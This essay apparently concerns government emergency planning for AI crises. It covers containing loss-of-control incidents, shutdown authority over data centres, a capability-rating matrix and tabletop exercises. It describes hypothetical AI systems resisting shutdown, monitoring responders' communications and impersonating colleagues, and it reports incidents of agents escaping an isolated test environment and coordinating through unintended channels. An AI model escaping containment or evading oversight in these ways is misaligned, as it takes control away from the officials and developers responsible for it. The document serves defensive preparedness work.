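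Their evidence that the approach worked well is weaker. They relied mainly on *The New York Times* and official documents, which they searched for terms such as "incident command system". This evidence can show that officials used the standard methods, which a presidential directive required anyway, but not that other methods would have done worse. They report that the Department of Health and Human Services led the response until FEMA took over in late March 2020. They count this as a sign that pandemics are managed like other disasters, but changing the lead agency mid-crisis supports the critics at least as much.

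Planning for one hazard at a time also caused problems outside the health service. *Evolving Disaster Response Practices during COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that evacuation centres in India, Japan and the Philippines ran short of masks, disinfectant, partitions and isolation rooms because planners had not expected people to flee a disaster during an epidemic.

Britain needed a plan for dangerous infectious diseases in general, written with several diseases in mind, so its failure doesn't settle the argument for either side. Generic capacity alone would not have told officials how to trace contacts, and a better flu plan would not have helped. South Korea had overhauled its system after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, and could test and trace people on a large scale early in 2020. The British inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on a single worst-case scenario for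 each risk. An AI annex could fail in the same way if planners had only one scenario in mind, such as a model copying itself across the internet. It would be safer to write the annex around the job of stopping an AI system, whoever is running it and whatever made it dangerous.

*Top hazards approach* (Bodas, Kirsch and Peleg, 2020) proposes an alternative in which each area ranks its hazards by local risk and plans separately for those at the top. It argues that a common plan groups together hazards that are too different. FEMA's planning guide already allows for much of this, since a hazard that ranks high enough gets its own annex, so the two approaches differ mainly in how much they keep in the common part. AI risk could easily be overlooked in a local ranking, as in the National Risk Register, because there is no record of past losses.

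### Where the cause makes a difference

Most of the argument for AI-specific planning concerns loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, follows the 2026 International AI Safety Report in using the term for cases where nobody can direct one or more AI systems any longer and regaining control would be enormously costly or impossible. He builds on two RAND reports from 2025. By his account, Somani and colleagues stress that organisations must be ready and able to work together, while Boudreaux and colleagues concentrate on the institutions that must be in place first. Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have since looked for gaps in how the UK government handles the same risk.

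Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops the system from acting freely, from neutralising the threat, which has to happen before anyone lifts the containment. He also distinguishes accidents, such as automated systems triggering one another faster than people can intervene, from cases in which an AI system works against human control. A flood plan has no equivalent to any of this. But this is only part of the response, and the usual reasons for treating AI as a special case apply to some tasks much more than others.

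Stopping an AI system that is still causing harm needs a plan specific to AI, because the outcome may depend on a decision in the first few minutes. Emergency managers already deal with sudden disasters such as earthquakes, but the shaking has usually stopped by the time they act, and they could not have shortened it. For AI accidents, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers, automatic stops like those that halt stock trading in a crash or shut down a nuclear reactor. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the AI system disconnected. Officials and companies would have to agree beforehand on what triggers a stop, who can override it and who can restart the system. Feeding and sheltering people would still take days or weeks and needs no special AI procedure.

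Circuit breakers suit only some of the accidents Gruetzemacher considers. He includes a gradual loss of control over years, as institutions come to depend on AI and people lose the skills to manage without it, with no sudden event to trip a breaker. He also leaves detection and verification outside his framework, although responders would need both to tell an accident from a hostile system. An annex should start with steps that make sense in either case, such as isolating the system until someone with authority approves a restart.

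A county can send its own fire engines to a fire, but it can stop an AI model in a company's data centre only if the company cooperates or the law lets officials compel it to. Even a company that wants to stop its model will need time to notice the problem and decide to act, so exercises should measure how long each step takes.

A government also has to plan for a company that hesitates to shut down its AI system, perhaps because it disagrees about the danger or would lose a lot of money. The plan should specify who can order a shutdown at each major developer, what legal power officials have if those people refuse, and how officials would check that the system has stopped. A developer cannot halt copies of its model that were stolen or that other people run from published weights. In those cases officials would have to work with whoever runs the computers, possibly in several countries.

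Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three classes by how far the response must disrupt infrastructure, and would require higher authority for each more drastic step. Developers could handle an incident confined to one data centre. Governments would decide whether to shut down groups of data centres or parts of the network, and cutting power on a large scale would need approval at the highest political level. This is a sensible way to match disruption to danger, but it gives the official on duty little help in recognising which class of incident she is facing.

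Existing American powers are poorly suited to the most drastic steps. Under the Communications Act of 1934, the president can close radio stations in a national emergency, but can close wire networks only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary issue emergency orders to protect the grid or restore its reliability, which is almost the opposite of cutting power to a region. Lawyers should settle beforehand whether either power could apply to an AI system that had escaped control inside the United States.

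**Damage to the responders' own tools.** An AI-driven attack, or the government's attempt to contain it, could cut off the phones and electricity that responders need. Penta and colleagues argue that managing any kind of disaster can itself cause harm, and AI containment could be an extreme case. Gruetzemacher expects that a widespread emergency shutdown of power and other infrastructure could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

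Generators and backup radios would help whatever caused the power cut. The AI-specific work is to find out what else depends on the equipment that officials may need to shut down. If a county's emergency call centre uses software in a particular data centre, officials should know that before they order the data centre to close. With a few hours' notice, hospitals could postpone operations and move patients who depend on machines, so the officials in charge of containment need a quick way to reach the people running the wider response.

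Unlike a flood, an AI system resisting shutdown could respond to what officials did. Security services have long experience of terrorists who change their plans in this way. The possibility affects how officials communicate and when they declare the emergency over. Emergency managers normally share information widely because it helps agencies work together. Here they might have to restrict details of the containment effort and confirm important orders in person or over a separate channel, in case the system could read their messages or imitate a colleague's voice.

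Responders would also find it harder to tell when the emergency is over. After a flood, engineers can inspect a bridge and reopen it. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment too early could put responders back where they started, with the system still able to act. The plan should name someone other than the developer to confirm that a restart is safe, since the developer has a commercial reason to hurry. It should also cover the case where nobody can be sure, and political leaders would have to choose between the known harm of staying offline and a danger from restarting that they can't measure.

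**Outcomes with no recovery.** Emergency plans normally assume that there will be a recovery. In the worst cases Gruetzemacher considers, people could never regain control, so he sees no use in planning a response and would invest in making those cases less likely. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from growing to a global scale, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. In the paper's model, the risk of extinction is the probability that prevention fails, times the probability that response then fails, times the probability that resilience then fails.

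Suppose, for illustration, that prevention fails one time in ten, response fails half the time after that, and resilience fails in a fifth of the remaining cases. The total risk is one in a hundred. Better planning that halved the failure rate of response would halve the total risk, and so would halving the failure rate of prevention. For a disaster of this kind, a planner can reasonably put money into whichever layer is cheapest to improve. But if a certain type of AI system would defeat every response and leave survivors no way to recover, response and resilience would always fail, so the total risk would be one in ten and response planning could not make up for weak prevention.

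Nobody knows how many AI catastrophes would be of that type, and preparation may change the number. Gruetzemacher argues that physical shutdown controls and stronger infrastructure could make some apparently hopeless cases very damaging but not hopeless. He adds that leaders will be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they know that people can get food and medicine while it lasts. This is a good reason to do the generic work well, even if AI were the only concern. He also suggests that good preparation might deter a hostile AI system from attempting a takeover, but this is much more speculative.

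### The model of cyber planning

American cyber planners already combine a generic plan with a specialised one. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016 works alongside the National Response Framework, which covers disasters in general. If hackers blacked out a city, investigators and technical experts would work under the cyber plan while other officials opened shelters and delivered fuel under the general framework. For a significant cyber incident, the agencies form a coordination group that can include the affected company. Officials grade incidents from zero to five and count those at level three or above as "significant", so they have partly agreed beforehand when to bring in the wider government.

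An AI plan could use the same structure, with its own technical response, its own severity scale and a link to the general framework. It could not copy everything, because the company's role may be different. A company under cyber attack is usually a victim and wants the attack to end, although it may not want publicity. In an AI incident, the company may have caused the problem and may face lawsuits. Officials would still depend on its engineers, but would need independent experts to check what the engineers told them.

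The table sorts the main tasks on this basis. "Adapted" means that an existing procedure would work with some changes for AI.

| Task | Type of plan | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Food, water, shelter and medical care | Generic | People need the same help whatever has cut off their supplies. |
| Staffing, transport and supplies | Generic | These needs come mainly from the response itself. |
| Backup power and communications | Adapted | Officials may have to cut networks or power themselves, and should know what depends on them. |
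| Public warning | Adapted | The alert system works for any hazard, but people may need help telling real messages from fake ones. |
| Command and coordination | Adapted | The usual structure needs a place for developers, data-centre operators and independent experts. |
| Detecting the incident | AI-specific | The first signs may be visible only inside a company. |
| Ordering and carrying out containment | AI-specific | Private firms hold the means, and minutes may matter. |
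| Approving a restart | AI-specific | The system may still be dangerous after it appears to have stopped. |

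## How to test a list of capabilities against many AI scenarios

A planner who has sorted response tasks into generic and AI-specific ones still has to decide which to prepare first, since no government can afford all of them. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose imagining many different AI crises, rating each government capability against each crisis, and applying a rule that turns the ratings into priorities. So far they have tried the method only in a small pilot, with ratings they assigned themselves.

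### Scenarios and capabilities

The method starts from four classes of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. Each class has three questions with two possible answers each, and the aim is to find a scenario for every combination of answers. For cyber threats, the questions are whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. That gives eight combinations, so a planner has to think about accidents as well as attacks. People who pick scenarios freely tend to write several versions of a threat they are already thinking about. The National Planning Scenarios, for example, include several versions of a terrorist attack.

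Eight scenarios in each of four classes would make 32, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another. The percentages it reports for individual capabilities fit 28 better.

Each capability is an action on a target, such as containing a deployed model or containing the computing power it runs on. Because the target is named, planners have to work out whether they would need help from the developer or from a data-centre operator. Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 capabilities by combining actions from the usual stages of incident response with eleven kinds of target.

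### Rating each capability

Raters first ask three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates. A capability is applicable if the scenario creates a need for it. It is deployable if a competent government could put it together in time without specific preparation. It is necessary if nothing could realistically replace it and the response would fail without it.

Raters then score each applicable capability from one to three on both effectiveness and side effects. An effectiveness score of one means the outcome would be no different from doing nothing, and a three means the capability would change the course of the crisis. A side-eff“one” means using the capability requires only money and effort. A three means severe harm, such as damage that lasts for years after the government stops using it, or that falls on people whom the crisis hardly threatened. Blacking out a region to stop an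 AI system could easily score three on both scales, which a single combined score would hide.

The ratings also depend on when the government acts. Raters divide the scenario into points in time and find the earliest one at which the need exists, a well-meaning government would know it should act and agree to do so, and the action could reach its target. They score effectiveness and side effects at that point. They judge the deployable gate at the last moment before delay would make the action less effective or more harmful. This gives the government as much time as possible to improvise, so any capability that still fails the gate needs preparation in advance.

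### Choosing a rule

Mengesha and colleagues count the scenarios in which a capability meets a set of conditions, rather than adding the ratings into a total. The conditions depend on what the government wants.

As an invented example, suppose a planner has four scenarios. In the first, AI agents spread from one data centre to another. In the second, criminals use a company's model to attack hospitals. In the third, a pathogen that someone designed with AI months earlier starts an epidemic. In the fourth, a faulty AI program corrupts a payment network's records before its operator switches it off. Coordination between agencies applies in all four scenarios and scores 2 for effectiveness and 1 for side effects. Containment scores 3 for effectiveness and 2 for side effects, but it applies only in the first two, because in the others no AI system is still doing harm. Suppose also that nothing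 could replace containment where it applies, that officials could manage without formal coordination, and that only the spreading agents threaten human survival.

| Rule | What counts | Coordination | Containment | Containment if side effects rise to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness at least 2, side effects at most 2 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness 3, side effects at most 2 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
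| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness at least 2, side effects 1 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Worst-case | As load-bearing, in existential scenarios only | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

A government following the no-regret rule would pay for coordination first, and one following the decisive-only rule would pay for containment. If officials then found that cutting off the data centre would also cut off two hospitals, containment's side effects would rise to 3. It would score nothing under either rule, even though it would still be the only capability that could end two of the four crises. Containment would keep its place under the load-bearing and worst-case rules, which set no limit on side effects. A planner who saw this pattern should look for ways to make containment less harmful, such as backup power for the hospitals,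 before dropping it from the list.

The rules need exact definitions before anyone starts counting. The paper itself defines coverage of the worst cases in two ways, one that counts only existential scenarios and one that also includes other global catastrophes.

### Why the scenarios have no probabilities

Mengesha and colleagues do not weight scenarios by likelihood, as an ordinary risk assessment would, because experts' forecasts about AI differ by orders of magnitude. A ranking built on those forecasts would mostly reflect whose forecast the planner had picked. It is also easier to say what a government would have to do if a model copied itself onto rented computers than to say how likely that is.

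But the researchers acknowledge that a method without explicit weights still has implicit ones. In the invented example, containment counts in two of the four scenarios under the no-regret rule. If the planner added four more scenarios about spreading agents, it would count in six of eight, even though nothing about the world had changed.

Choices like this affect the real library too. One of the three questions for loss of control is whether an AI system has already gone through recursive self-improvement, so half of the combinations in that class assume it has. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the researchers chose the most severe one. They also compared the library with five possible worlds of 2030 published by the UK's Government Office for Science. Every scenario could happen in at least two of these worlds, but most would not fit the one where AI advances slowly.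 A planner who expects slow progress could reasonably object that the library favours the view that progress will be fast.

It is probably best to try several sets of weights on the same ratings, which takes little extra work. If coordination stays near the top whether fast progress gets a weight of 10 per cent or 90 per cent, officials can prioritise it without agreeing on the forecast. If the order changes, they at least know which disagreement affects the ranking.

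### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues ran out of time and rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and joint international action ranked near the top under most rules. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilisation counted in 4 per cent of scenarios and containing deployed systems came first with 32 per cent. The researchers suggest that if the ranking holds up, a government could start work on coordination before deciding how much risk it will accept.

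That agreement between rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rules overlap. All five require an effectiveness of at least 2, and any capability that passes the decisive-only or do-no-harm rule in a scenario also passes the no-regret rule. The rankings would therefore tend to be similar even if the ratings were poor.

The results on preparation are more useful. In 62 per cent of the ratings for loss-of-control scenarios, raters judged that the government would need a capability it could not improvise in time. The figure was 57 per cent for concentration of power, 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyber threats. The difference is plausible, since no agency has the job of recapturing an AI system. It may also partly reflect what the raters knew, because people find it easier to imagine improvising with institutions they have seen at work.

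In one loss-of-control scenario, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, meaning both necessary and at least partly effective. A government that builds its capabilities one at a time may therefore get little protection until it has nearly the whole set. But the rating instructions raise this number, because they count a capability as necessary if other essential measures depend on it. Responders must detect a runaway system before they can contain it, for example, so detection and containment both count. The figure mainly suggests that the response involves many steps that depend on one another, and that exercises should test them together from start to finish. In a scenario about a race to build artificial general intelligence, no capabilities were indispensable. The list may lack what that scenario needs, or the race may not be a problem that emergency responders can solve.

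Containment, which covered computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure, was the only family of capabilities that existential scenarios required and other global catastrophes did not. But containing deployed systems must also have been decisive in at least two scenarios not classed as existential, because its 32 per cent rating equals about nine scenarios and the researchers classed only seven as existential. Some of the others may be cyber scenarios, whose severity the researchers had not coded. They also rated only 13 capabilities, four of which were for containment, and any of the 52 unrated ones might show the same pattern.

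The percentages should not go into a budget request, because they come from so few ratings, all by the people who designed the method. Two colleagues who have discussed the same scenarios for a summer may agree because they share assumptions. The pilot does show that five people can build a working matrix in a few months and that the matrix raises questions a government would otherwise miss. Mengesha and colleagues make much the same claim and say they hold the specific ranking "lightly".

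### Expert panels and audits

A government using the method would first need better ratings. Rating 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios requires up to five judgments on each of 1,820 pairs, too many for any one expert. Mengesha and colleagues would give each expert part of the matrix, with enough overlap to measure how far they agree. The experts would argue each case in words, and someone else would convert the arguments into scores, so that differences in how generously people score would not be mistaken for differences of opinion. The researchers also tried language models as raters, but would want to check them against human experts before relying on them. The panel should include people who run data centres and emergency rooms, because a specialist in AI policy may not know how long it takes to move a ward full of patients.

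Even perfect ratings would show only which capabilities a government needs. The deployable gate assumes a generally competent government, but governments differ in what they can do. For example, a country that hosts large data centres can order them to cut off a model, while its neighbour may have to request this. Each government therefore has to audit the capabilities it has, perhaps as part of an existing exercise such as Britain's National Capabilities Assessment, which tests how well the government could respond to emergencies in general.

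Britain already accepts that it has a gap in its capabilities. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, the minister for AI announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a government capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents (Narayan, 2026). *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) warns that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle. Narayan also reported several cases that summer in which AI agents had gone beyond their operators' intentions. The affected organisations had all met their countries' cyber security standards, which suggests that auditors should ask to see a capability working rather than rely on a certificate.

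An audit should cover contacts as well as equipment. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking which trusted links already exist with AI companies and foreign regulators. They cite *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, for the claim that governments built their response networks during past crises, not before them. But the paper draws nearly the opposite lesson, that crises mostly speed up the use of existing institutions and rarely create new ones.

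The cases mostly support that reading. Central banks and finance ministries led the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08, and governments then strengthened an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new, but it had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response, and much of the information passed through informal contacts with companies. Even so, some hospital trusts shut down their systems because central advice came too late. During COVID-19 the World Health Organization had no power to enforce a common response, and countries responded separately.

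Wilkinson and colleagues mainly ask which crises lead to lasting international rules, and three cases cannot settle how to run a response. Still, the case of the hospital trusts is a good argument for making the contacts early. The paper recommends giving national AI safety and security institutes a formal role in crises and agreeing beforehand on the conditions that would activate emergency powers.

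### Exercises

Governments have published little about exercises for AI crises. The most useful account is *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila developed the exercise it describes and ran it with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in a crisis over FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that their government had backed and that criminals were using for cyber attacks. In the second round, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards and published its weights, so the officials lost the influence they had had over a single company.

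The officials spent time debating whether they were in a national crisis, and afterwards wanted thresholds agreed in advance. They could not judge the model's risks without relying on its developer. They had no baseline assessment of their infrastructure's exposure, so they could not decide what to protect first. International negotiations moved too slowly to help.

Two of these problems would be easy to miss in a matrix. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately leave out triggers, so officials cannot use their method to determine when a crisis has started. Their raters also assume that the government means well and will agree to act once it knows it should. In the exercise, however, acting against FlowGPT meant admitting a failure of governance and damaging a company the state had paid for, which gave the government a strong reason to wait.

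The exercise covered only cyber attacks, and talking through a shutdown does not show that one would work. American exercises have been narrower still. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024) describes the first exercise on AI security incidents that the federal government held with companies. On 13 June 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) brought together more than 50 experts for four hours to practise sharing information about an attack involving an AI-enabled system. CISA later used a second exercise to test a draft playbook, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

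RAND has gone further with its "Day After AGI" series, in which participants act out a meeting of the US National Security Council's most senior committee. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants gave priority to rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists proposals from a biological scenario, including monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities and better early warning of outbreaks. A planner can compare such requests with the matrix. If participants keep asking for something that scored badly or isn't on the list, the ratings are worth rechecking.

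AI companies are also planning for worst cases, as Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. Officials should try to join the companies' rehearsals, because a company practising alone will not find out whether the government's emergency number works.

### When to revise the list

Mengesha and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on signposts, which are events that would prompt them to revisit the scenario library and its ratings. The incidents Narayan described would be good candidates. In one, an AI agent used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels nobody had intended them to use. These incidents all happened in testing or development, and Narayan thought existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented them. But the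 questions behind the scenario library don't cover whether the harm comes from one AI system or from many acting together, and containing hundreds of agents may differ from containing one. A planner could add that question now and schedule a yearly revision in case no signpost appears.
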